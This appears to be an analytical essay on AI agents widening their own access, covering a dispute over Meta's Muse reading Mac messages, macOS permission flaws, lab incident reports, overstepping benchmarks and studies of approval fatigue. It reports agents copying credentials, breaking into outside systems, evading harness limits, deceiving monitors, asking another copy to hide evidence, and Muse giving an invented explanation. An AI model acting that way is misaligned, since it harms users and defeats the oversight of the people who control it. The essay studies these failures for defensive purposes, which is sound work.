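Aten posted screenshots in which Muse asked him about a conversation he was having in Messages, Apple's texting app, and said he had never given it access. By 28 September, AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) made the stronger claim that Muse uploaded past and present messages even when a user had told it not to. Two days later, the headline of Europa Press' *Un usuario de Mac denuncia que Muse de Meta leyó sus mensajes* (2026) made the weaker claim that Muse had read messages without *explicit* permission. In his columns, Aten complains that he had refused permission, which is different from never having given it. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, quotes him as saying he had "explicitly declined to connect Messages" and then found Messages enabled in Muse's settings.

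By 30 September Meta had rejected the claim. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, said that Muse can read messages only if Full Disk Access is on in macOS and a "Messages Connector" is on in Muse. The user controls both settings. Meta could therefore accept that Muse read the messages while denying that it did so without consent.

Aten answered in a second column. Heer reads it as suggesting that Aten had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, and that Muse could still read his messages afterwards. But Aten doesn't quite say so, and Heer found the order of events confusing. The dispute depends heavily on whether Full Disk Access was ever on, and Aten, the only witness, hasn't made that clear.

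On 2 October, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access, but it did not name any company. Some readers came to treat the complaint as fact. In late November, hrbrmstr (2026), in *Nothing To Be A-Muse-d About*, a guide to talking relatives out of using Muse, stated without qualification that the agent had read private messages it was told not to read.

### Tests of the macOS side

In *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), Manton Reece tried to reproduce what Aten said Muse had done. Reece develops Micro.blog, a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside a sandbox. He added test code that tried to read the Messages database on his own Mac, and macOS blocked it. He then considered whether Muse might have gone through another app that already had Full Disk Access, such as Terminal. When he built a prototype of this, macOS showed a prompt requesting permission for his app to control Terminal.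 Reece thinks Aten would have noticed that prompt.

The first test is good evidence about macOS in its normal state. The second relies on the assumption that Aten didn't approve the permission prompt and then forget about it. That is easy to do when the prompt appears among several others during set-up, and macOS doesn't normally show it again.

*Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer who installed Muse in a virtual machine and recorded what a new user sees. An app cannot request Full Disk Access through a standard dialog. It can only open the right page of System Settings, which Muse does. Johnson concluded that if Muse uploaded Aten's Messages database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point, unless Muse had found a way around macOS's protections that Apple didn't know about.

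This conclusion is sound, but it covers only the database. In November, Reuters worked with staff of the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute to test how Muse could reach Signal messages. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse used Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac, but that the same requests failed on an iPhone. An agent that can see the screen can presumably also read an open Messages conversation without Full Disk Access, though Aten would still have had to approve other permissions. The enabled connector and the report that Muse uploaded past messages fit Muse reading the database better, but Aten's screenshots of one current conversation fit either method.

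### Muse's explanation

When Aten asked Muse how it knew about the conversation, it answered, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history." It added that it hadn't been reading his texts. According to The Verge, quoted in Tsai's *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (2026), Muse had no good answer when Aten asked how it received the previews. Reece considers the explanation a hallucination.

The invented explanation was plausible. 9to5Mac reported that macOS temporarily kept every notification, including message text, in a single unencrypted database, though Apple seems to have addressed this in 2024. On Android phones, the explanation would have been correct. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister on Signal, and a colleague then found that Muse had permission to read Android notifications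 by default. Reuters ran its own test on an Android phone and confirmed that Muse could read messages through notifications.

So the answer was a reasonable guess about how an agent like Muse might see a message, and a language model can produce such a guess whether or not it is true of the user's computer. If the text from Muse's harness included part of a conversation but not how the harness obtained it, the model had no record of that to consult when Aten asked. Helix's three accounts of the Cincinnati incident had the same weakness, but Cuadros could compare them with a log. Muse's denial also fits badly with Stone's reply, since the Messages connector, which is meant for reading messages, was enabled when Aten looked.

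Muse probably invented the route but not the messages. Meta staff did tell colleagues that Muse had brought up orders they hadn't placed and bank balances that weren't theirs, though Reuters couldn't establish whether these were inventions or other people's data. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team thought Muse was hallucinating because of built-in prompts that push it to contact users between sessions. But hallucination can't easily explain Aten's case, because he recognized the conversation as one he was having.

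### Can the settings pane show what an app can reach?

The Privacy & Security settings in macOS, the obvious place to check, can list an app as blocked from a folder that it can still read. Howard Oakley, who writes the Eclectic Light Company website, demonstrated this in April 2026 in *Why you can't trust Privacy & Security*. He wrote a small app that opens a text file from the Documents folder in two ways. One button goes straight to the folder, so macOS asks for consent. The other shows an Open dialog, where choosing a folder is enough to give the app access.

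Oakley gave the app consent and then switched off its access to Documents in the settings. The first button stopped working, as it should. He then chose the Documents folder once in the Open dialog. After that, the first button worked again, although the settings still showed the app's access as off. Moving the switch made no difference. To end the access, he had to run a reset command in Terminal and restart the Mac.

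The system log, which records TCC's decisions, showed that after Oakley picked the folder in the dialog, macOS stopped referring the app's requests for that folder to TCC. The settings kept displaying a restriction that no longer applied. This affected only the chosen folder, so picking Desktop or Downloads did not give the app access to Documents.

These tests don't show that Muse could have reached Aten's messages in this way. Oakley tested the settings for individual folders but not Full Disk Access, which protects the Messages database. Aten would presumably have had to select the Messages folder in a dialog. He is unlikely to have done so by accident, because macOS keeps it inside a Library folder that is normally hidden. But the tests mean that a switch that is off is weak evidence that an app has no access. The pane also shows only the current position of a switch, so Aten couldn't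 have used it to check whether Full Disk Access had been on a week earlier.

### Three readings

**Aten granted access and forgot, or didn't understand what he was granting.** Tsai, who develops Mac apps that need Full Disk Access, thinks this is what happened. Both tests of macOS support it, and so does Aten's second column if Heer reads it correctly. A misunderstanding is likely because macOS has no standard dialog for this permission, so each app writes its own instructions and the user mostly reads the developer's text, not Apple's. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, adds that many people assume a Mac protects them as an iPhone does, where no permission gives another company's app access to Messages. But granting Full Disk Access takes several deliberate steps, which makes it harder to forget. This explanation also accounts for only one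 of the two settings. It is complete only if Aten is also wrong about having declined the connector.

**Muse's own settings may have been faulty.** Muse might have failed to save Aten's refusal to share his messages, or switched the Messages connector on later. Either fault would have exposed the messages only if Muse also had Full Disk Access, which macOS requires for reading the Messages database. Aten might have granted that access so Muse could work with his files, while declining the connector. If the connector then came on anyway, Johnson's claim that Aten granted Full Disk Access and Aten's claim that he refused to share his messages would both be true. macOS would not have blocked Muse, because Full Disk Access covers the Messages database as well as other files.

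There is little direct evidence for such a fault. The default permission on Android shows that Muse could start with access its user didn't remember approving, but that was a different operating system and a different setting. The security researcher Patrick Wardle found that other software on the same Mac could change an undocumented Muse setting, but that setting concerned dictation, and nothing suggests that anyone tampered with Aten's settings. Reece tested macOS, not Muse, and Johnson's conclusion is about Full Disk Access, so neither rules out a faulty connector.

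**macOS was faulty.** This must be true if Muse read the database and Full Disk Access was never on. It isn't impossible, and Tsai's *Posts Tagged "Transparency Consent and Control (TCC)"* lists a 2024 post about ways around TCC. But macOS blocked Reece's app as Apple intended, and Johnson found nothing to suggest a flaw. Customers had earlier reported the opposite problem to Tsai, in which they tried to give an app Full Disk Access and the grant didn't work or didn't last.

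If Aten did turn the permission off and Muse still had information from his messages, a more ordinary explanation than a flaw in macOS is that Muse may have copied them earlier. Muse keeps data in Meta's cloud, and turning off access on the Mac wouldn't delete what was already there. If Muse had information from a message that arrived after the permission was turned off, the earlier copy couldn't explain it, but Muse could still have read the message from the screen.

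A fault in macOS is the least likely of the three explanations. Choosing between the other two depends on the connector, and the public evidence about that is Aten's recollection on one side and Meta's general description of its product on the other. Johnson went further on social media, saying that Aten refused to admit, even to himself, that he had granted access. Johnson may be right about Full Disk Access, but that doesn't answer the complaint about the connector.

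### The records that would have decided it

Two dated records, one from macOS and one from Muse, would have been enough to separate the readings if Muse took the messages from the database:

| Reading | Full Disk Access for Muse | Messages Connector |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten or misunderstood grant | On before Muse read the messages | Switched on by the user |
| Fault in Muse's settings | On before Muse read the messages | On with no action by the user, or after a refusal |
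| Fault in macOS | Never on, or off when Muse read the messages | Either |

A third record, of which program opened the database and when, would have shown whether Muse used the database at all.

Meta was the most likely to have a record of the connector's history, because the agent runs on its servers. hrbrmstr notes that Meta promises users in its marketing a full audit trail of everything Muse has done. It is less clear whether that trail includes changes to settings as well as actions such as sending an email. Aten reported finding the connector on, but did not report when it was turned on or what turned it on.

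The Mac's system log can include TCC's decisions, as Oakley's extracts show, but few users know how to read it, and macOS deletes older entries to save space. The settings pane has no history. Tsai points out that users also can't see what an app did with Full Disk Access. Since 2025, macOS has been able to report TCC events to security software, which companies often install but home users rarely do. Such software can also stop an app from reading the messages. North Pole Security's *Protect iMessage Database from Unauthorized Access* explains how to restrict the Messages folder to Apple's own programs, so that even an app with Full Disk Access can't open it.

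Aten would have had to set up any of these tools before he needed them. A simpler one is SetShot, an app by the Mac writer Adam Engst that takes snapshots of System Settings and shows what has changed between them. Snapshots taken before and after Aten installed Muse might have shown whether he had turned on Full Disk Access. But *CCATP #844* (podfeet, 2026) reports that SetShot has to ask for Full Disk Access too, even though it only needs to read the settings.

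## Why do agents widen their own access, and how often?

Aten and Meta disagree about whether a person gave a permission. In the Cincinnati case, nobody disputes that Helix went further than anyone had asked, but it's unclear why. There are four common explanations: training rewards models for finishing tasks, instructions call for both initiative and caution, models take vague remarks as approval, and nothing enforces the limits. These explanations are compatible and Helix's conduct fits all of them, so the case doesn't show which matters most. Tests on other agents provide somewhat better evidence.

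### Training that rewards finishing the task

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. If the score depends only on whether the agent completes the task, an agent that meets a locked file, finds another way in and finishes will score higher than one that stops to ask. After enough of this training, a model may look for a way round a refusal just as it would for a missing file.

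OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains evidence that fits this account. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the family of models released that July, went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects this is partly because the new model is more persistent at the highest settings for reasoning effort, which control how much a model thinks before it acts. In one case involving OpenAI's own staff, a job on a remote machine could not read its cloud files. The agent searched hidden stores of saved credentials, copied access tokens to that machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running, but had not authorized it to find and move credentials. This gave the agent new access, and comparing the machine's stored tokens before and after the task would have revealed it.

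One would expect training that rewards finishing to produce this kind of persistence, but OpenAI only suspects the link. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during hacking exercises, and identified two tendencies. One was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify carrying on. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The behaviour appeared in training runs but did not become more common as they went on, which suggests that the tasks weren't directly rewarding it.

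That counts against the simplest version of the explanation, although what Helix did is closer to recklessness than to biased reasoning. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on a large set of delegated tasks. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort, which also fits the explanation poorly. But the tasks had a five-minute limit, and OpenAI's warning concerns long coding sessions, so persistence may not have had time to matter.

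Rewards for finishing tasks also explain some cases better than others. Shlegeris's agent had already completed its task when it began updating the desktop computer, so it had no obstacle left to overcome.

### Instructions that ask for both initiative and caution

Under its guidelines, Helix was supposed to be resourceful before asking, but also to ask whenever it was uncertain. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* proposes the term "directive weighting error" for how Helix resolved this conflict. After a forwarded article made the benefits of acting more prominent, Helix gave more weight to a general instruction to show initiative than to a specific instruction not to install the tool. Unlike TCC's rules, Helix's instructions had no order of precedence.

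The term describes the outcome well, but whenever a model breaks one instruction while following another, an observer can say that it gave the second too much weight. The idea would explain such failures only if we could use it to predict when a prohibition will hold and when it will fail. A single case can't test such a prediction because there is nothing to compare it with. Helix might have installed the tool even if its guidelines had never mentioned resourcefulness, and it might have obeyed the refusal if Cuadros had sent it directly instead of leaving it to Atlas. Cuadros and Maiga accept that they have not established a mechanism or shown whether the error depends on the model. They suggest testing whether general encouragement can override specific prohibitions across several models and sets of safeguards.

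Some evidence suggests that the wording of instructions affects how much agents overstep. OpenAI observed that GPT-5.6 Sol's overstepping can be more pronounced when its standing instructions emphasize persistence. Wording that favours caution also has a large effect. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmless jobs such as tidying a folder, using two versions of each job that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. In these paired scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped at a rate of 17.1% without the statement and never did so with it.

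Agents usually obey a specific limit if it is in the same prompt as the task. Helix had received its limit hours earlier, in a message from another agent. Receiving the limit earlier and separately from the task may have mattered more than any conflict between initiative and caution. An experiment on how agents weigh directives would need to separate these two effects.

### Vague assent read as approval

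Cuadros wrote "continué" and Helix took it as permission to install. This could be an instance of a broader habit. OpenAI says its models tend to assume that an action is allowed unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. An agent with that habit treats silence as permission, so it can widen its access without misreading a reply.

Agents can also exceed approval that is unambiguous. In another case from OpenAI's staff, a user authorized an agent to delete three named virtual machines. The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking and ran its clean-up on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost.

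Agents that consult the user overstep less often, as we would expect if ambiguity were an important cause. Zhang and colleagues found overstepping in 14.0% of runs in which the agent consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after they adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This is still a correlation, and it probably overstates how much asking helps in practice. The "user" in these tests was another language model told to refuse anything out of bounds, whereas a real person may be busy, or swayed by how the agent words the question.

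Agents asked the user in fewer than a third of runs. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports that when models act, they ask less often than their own judgments suggest they should, so recognizing unclear cases is only part of the problem. Developers also have reason to discourage questions, because an agent that keeps asking is tiresome to use. One test in OpenAI's system card treats needless requests for confirmation as avoiding the task.

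### No enforced rule

No setting or program enforced the refusal Helix had received. This helps explain why an attempt succeeds, but it is a weaker explanation of why an agent makes one. Cuadros and Maiga concede that unsafe engineering partly explains their case, but argue that it would not by itself predict Helix's odd behaviour of announcing that it had approval and starting the installation in the same turn. They also concede that models are generally imperfect at resolving conflicting instructions, which might explain this behaviour too.

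In Qu and colleagues' tests, the choice of harness had the largest effect on how often agents overstepped. Agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, in three products set to permissive modes (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI). In OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks before continuing, they overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the harness.

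Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands and two other harnesses, and found almost no difference between them, with averages from 18.1% to 19.7%. They had deliberately left the forbidden actions possible in all three. The studies probably differ because the harness matters when it stops the agent and waits for a person, but matters much less when it only gives the agent a way to ask.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, supports the view that agents mostly use openings people have left. The company reviewed recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find that staff had misconfigured sandboxes and that models had made use of those mistakes.

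### Ambient persuasion and prompt injection

Cuadros and Maiga use a second term, "ambient persuasion", for the circumstances that preceded Helix's conduct. An agent reads ordinary material while working and then does something that neither the material nor the user asked for. The term applies only when nobody wrote the material to manipulate an agent, it did not arrive through a security flaw, and the user was not pressing for the action.

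Prompt injection, by contrast, needs an attacker, who puts instructions into a web page, email or document that an agent is likely to read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user. Both problems arise because a language model receives instructions and reading material as one stream of text and separates them imperfectly, but they need different defences. A filter can look for text that gives an agent orders, but it would not catch an enthusiastic article written for human developers unless it also blocked much of what the agent needs to read.

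Cuadros and Maiga coded six features of the article, drawn from research on persuasion, including a well-known source, signs that others were adopting the tool, and an assurance that installation was easy. They chose these features after the incident and note that most technology announcements have similar ones. Helix had presumably read plenty of promotional writing before without installing anything. It had also recommended this tool before the article arrived, so the article may have revived an existing plan or had no effect. To find out, someone would have to run the same agent in the same conditions with and without the article.

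Zhang and colleagues built 87 pairs of tasks in which one version contained a malicious injection and the other an ordinary pressure, such as a vague instruction or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden one. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with an injection and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure, so they evidently don't need hostile text to overstep. The second figure doesn't measure ambient persuasion, though, because it covers twelve kinds of pressure, several of which are in the user's own instructions.

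The gap may partly reflect developers' efforts to resist attacks. On OpenAI's test of injections through search and other tools, scores rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is perfect. The test uses known attacks, and a determined attacker can devise new ones to get around an agent's defences, whereas an innocent article doesn't adapt to them.

### What the laboratories have found in their own records

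Anthropic's September assessment shows how much a measured rate depends on the situations it covers. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar or worse severity beyond the four it already knew of. It then recreated elements of those incidents in simulation. In a hacking exercise with no permissible solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The scan covered a huge variety of work, most of which gave a model no opportunity to attack anyone, while the simulation gave it one every time, so neither result measures how often an agent on someone's laptop would cause such harm.

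Milder cases are more common. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that normally required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has since cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

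These cases differ in what the agent gained. Running commands on a server gave it access to a machine that was not its user's, which is privilege escalation by any definition. Using link shorteners got it around a limit in its harness but did not change its operating system permissions. Submitting the form was an overstep, but it gave the agent no new access. Because the review presents examples, it can show what agents do when something blocks them, but not how often they do it.

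OpenAI tried to estimate how the frequency of unwanted behaviour changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. It had both models continue partly completed coding sessions from its own staff, while another model simulated the computer's responses. An automated monitor then graded the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or evading security controls. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size in real use by its staff. It found no case at level 4, which requires a broader misaligned plan.

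OpenAI plots the rates in a chart and describes them as low. Both models started from the same points, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate alone. The simulation was fairly realistic. When asked to pick the real session from a pair, a model chose the simulated one 42% of the time, while guessing at random would give 50%. But level 3 also covers deleted data and sensitive uploads, so its rates are weak evidence of how often agents gain permissions.

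The published figure closest to this subject comes from Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on that model's system card, Anthropic counted "subagent permission escalation" separately and found it in less than 0.01% of completions. A subagent is a helper that an agent starts for part of its task, so the term presumably refers to helpers that ended up with more permissions than they should have had. The figure excludes software installation, administrator rights and permissions that a user approved.

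Counts of this kind also include only what the monitor detects. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would not have flagged what Claude Mythos 5 did. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitoring treated this as true. The incidents OpenAI reported with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Discussing that model, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, warned that further training could teach models to evade monitoring more successfully, and that ordinary tests before release can't rule this out. A falling rate would therefore be reassuring only if the monitoring remained as good as before.

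### Rates in benchmarks

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, avoid some of these problems because researchers know in advance what would count as overstepping. Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the user's request, what would count as completing it, and one or more actions that would exceed it. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum about an error but may not post there from the user's account. They used a model to judge the record of each run, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 verdicts about overstepping.

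Qu and colleagues counted an action if it fell outside what the user had authorized and either changed something or read sensitive material, such as stored keys. *SNARE* (2026) builds on their work by adapting its scenarios to draw out such actions.

| Benchmark | Choice of tasks | Runs | Share with overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Modelled on known failures; 118 of 286 contain a malicious injection | 6,864 | 19.2% overall, 10.5% to 26.6% by model, effort and harness |
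| Qu and colleagues | 500 coding scenarios that separate cautious from overeager behaviour | About 7,500 | 0.2% to 27.7% by model and harness |
| *SNARE* | Coding scenarios adapted to elicit overstepping | 10,000 | 19.51% |

Two of the totals are close to one in five, but this is probably a coincidence, since the tasks and definitions differ. The totals also don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary tasks, because all three benchmarks concentrate on situations in which overstepping is likely. Qu and colleagues discarded any scenario in which a scripted cautious agent and a scripted overeager one triggered the same traps. This is sensible for comparing agents but makes the rates useless as estimates for everyday work. Zhang and colleagues may also have undercounted overstepping, because they counted only the actions on their list, so an agent could overstep in an unforeseen way and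 still pass.

A more basic problem for studying permission gains is that these tests mostly measure what agents do with access they already have. Zhang and colleagues' sandbox allowed the forbidden actions from the start, because they wanted to see whether agents would refrain from them. An agent that posts to the forum, deletes an email or reads a private file there has usually gained no new permission. Only 32 of the 286 tasks concern software development, where installing packages and changing settings are routine. An agent could score badly on this benchmark without adding to its permissions, or score well and still ask its user for Full Disk Access when access to a single folder would do.

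## Do people understand what they approve?

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a language model stood in for the user. On a real computer, a person answers the agent, and people sometimes approve requests they would have refused on reflection. They may not read the prompt, may misunderstand what it allows, or may fail to foresee what the agent will do with the access.

These failures need different remedies. Making a prompt harder to miss doesn't help someone who read it and misunderstood it. Clearer wording can help that person, but not someone who had no way of knowing what the agent would do next. Most of the evidence is about people who don't read prompts, partly because that failure is the easiest to measure. One cause is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many similar prompts, but people also ignore prompts they have rarely seen before.

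### Permission prompts before agents

Researchers studied this on phones and desktop computers long before people ran agents on them. In 2011, Android showed a list of permissions when someone installed an application, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether the list informed users. They surveyed 308 Android users online and, without mentioning security, watched 25 people in a coffee shop install a coupon application on their own phones.

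Of the 24 people whose attention could be scored, four looked at the list of permissions. Ten knew about the list but didn't look at it, and three of those ten said they used to read it. The other ten didn't know it was there. In the survey, a similar share of respondents (17.5%) said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed something.

Each survey respondent also saw three permissions and picked out what each one allowed. Only 8 of the 302 who answered every question got all three right. This result understates what people understood, because an answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one. About half of the answers included at least one correct choice. People often had the general idea but misjudged how far the permission went. For example, Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you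 money", and nearly as many people thought it let an application charge their credit card as thought it let the application make a call.

People who said they had looked at permissions got 30% of the answers right, compared with 19% for everyone else, so even they misunderstood most of what they were asked. The researchers had trouble too, because they wrote a question about the camera permission and later discovered that any application could view or edit the user's photos without needing a permission.

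On Windows, the problem went beyond the wording of the prompt, because someone who doesn't know that there are two levels of rights can hardly judge a request to move from one to the other. In *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?*, Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) studied how 45 people used their accounts and responded to User Account Control. All 45 used an administrator account, and 91% were unaware of the benefits of a more limited account or the risks of their own. By the researchers' standard, 69% did not use User Account Control correctly.

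#### What applications did after approval

Neither study tracked what programs did with their access. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) logged each time an application used a protected resource on modified Android phones, which 36 people used for a week. The applications made 27 million requests, and in 75% of them the user had no sign that the application was running, usually because the screen was off.

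Participants then came back to the laboratory, looked at screenshots from their week and learned what an application had been accessing at each moment. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they were shown. Their most common reason was that the application didn't seem to need the data. They objected to 43% of requests from applications in the background and 29% of those from applications they were using.

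Some of these objections were probably mistaken, since the researchers asked only what participants believed an application needed. But the study was designed to test whether the access matched people's expectations, and often it did not. Wijesekera and colleagues concluded that asking only on first use is not enough, because a user may sensibly grant a request in one situation and then be surprised when the application keeps using the access in others. TCC on macOS still asks only on first use. Asking every time was not practical either, because applications invoked the most sensitive permissions about 213 times an hour for each user.

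#### How quickly attention fades

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports from brain imaging that activity in visual processing areas fell sharply the second time a person saw a security warning, and fell further after that. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, describes a study that scanned 15 people on five consecutive days. Their attention declined over the five days, although it partly recovered overnight.

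Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people make worse decisions after repeated warnings, which brain scans cannot show. For three weeks, 102 students chose and reviewed phone applications. The researchers named four permissions that no application should have, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and had the students pass a quiz on them. The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, compared with 160 images of warnings a day for the participants in the scanner. At first they refused 87% of the applications that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76%.

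The quiz makes misunderstanding an unlikely explanation here. Inattention is the obvious one, and it would explain why changing the warnings' appearance helped. But some students may have noticed the permission and installed the application anyway, because the alternative was to find another application and nothing bad had happened the last time. The record is the same whether a person never looked at the prompt or read it, understood it and didn't care.

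#### What Android changed

Android 6 (2015) stopped asking users to approve a list of sensitive permissions at installation. Applications instead had to ask while they were running, and users could withdraw a permission later. Android 10 (2019) let users allow location access only while they were using the application. Android 11 (2020) added one-time grants for location, the camera and the microphone, and began withdrawing permissions from applications that the user hadn't opened for months.

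The percentages from these early studies therefore describe a system that Android has since replaced, and they don't apply directly to agents. Android's changes are still informative, though. The 2015 change gave people more context for their decisions, and later ones limited how long a bad decision could stay in effect.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Coding agents ask for permission far more often than phone applications do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026), their prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

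Many people avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns them off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions through which an agent does most of its work.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, while accepting that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. Those rates are too close to tell the two reviewers apart, and 97% is lower than both. Judging whether people understand what they approve requires knowing which requests they reject, and the overall rate doesn't show that.

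The comparison with plans is more informative, but it has the same problem. A user may reject a plan because it is clumsy, incomplete or not what they had in mind. A permission prompt often concerns one step of a job the user has already accepted in outline, so there is less to object to. The 39% shows that Claude Code's users are willing to say no, but not that they would reject more commands if they read them.

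The approval rate may also have risen from the 93% reported in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users may have become less attentive, but agents may also have become better at proposing acceptable commands, or Anthropic may have counted differently. However, people who write rules to approve routine commands automatically see prompts only for the remaining commands, which should be less routine. If they still approve nearly all of those, that is some evidence for Anthropic's reading.

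Starting a session with the prompts off is a deliberate choice, unlike failing to read them, and it is sometimes reasonable. Someone who runs an agent in a container with nothing valuable inside risks little by turning them off. On a laptop full of personal files, the same choice exposes everything the user's account can access. The 25% figure combines both situations, so it reflects how much people dislike the prompts but doesn't measure how much risk they accept.

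### One dangerous command in a coding session

Resolving these ambiguities requires showing people a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

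Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check that approves or blocks an agent's actions in the user's place, and it blocked 937, or 89%. In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester blocked one that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
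|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the software check, about 5%, so adding them as a second check would have improved the result very little. They blocked 15% of the commands that the software caught, perhaps because those were easier to recognize as dangerous.

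#### Does the experiment show fatigue?

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, and it fits what Vance and colleagues found over a longer period. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. If it did not, testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster from the start. Anthropic also does not say how many testers were in each group.

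Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it explains the smaller part of the problem, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, when they had seen few prompts. They may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in other work, or they may have read the commands without understanding them or without minding what they did.

The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the vendor recorded only the decision. After each person passed the permissions page, Felt and colleagues asked what had been on it, and the same simple question would have helped here. Eye tracking is another option. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded gaze and physiological signals from 36 people as they worked with a coding agent, although it studied how people check the agent's output rather than how they answer permission prompts.

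#### Whose computer was it?

The testers had nothing of their own to protect. A command that would wipe a disk is much less alarming in an environment that a research vendor will probably delete afterwards than on one's own laptop. The vendor was also paying them to take part in a coding study, so questioning a prompt may have seemed like a distraction from the job. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. It is hard to say which effect was larger, but I expect having nothing to lose mattered more, so the true rate on people's own machines may well be higher than 13.6%.

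The students in Vance and colleagues' study at first refused 87% of the risky applications. They knew exactly what to look for, the warnings were in ordinary language, and the instructions said that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous applications. Anthropic's testers had none of these advantages. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that the testers' 13.6% reflects these particular people and prompts, and the lack of guidance on what to watch for, rather than a fixed limit on human attention.

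Anthropic also had a reason to want this result. It published the study in an announcement that auto mode would become the default for most of its individual and team plans, and a poor score for people strengthens the case for that change. This is more a reason to doubt the comparison between people and Anthropic's check than to doubt the testers' own score. If the company chose commands of the kind its check was built to catch, the check's 89% would overstate its performance, but the testers' 13.6% would still reflect what people approved. Doubting the testers' score means doubting the task they were given, and there are fair grounds for doing so.

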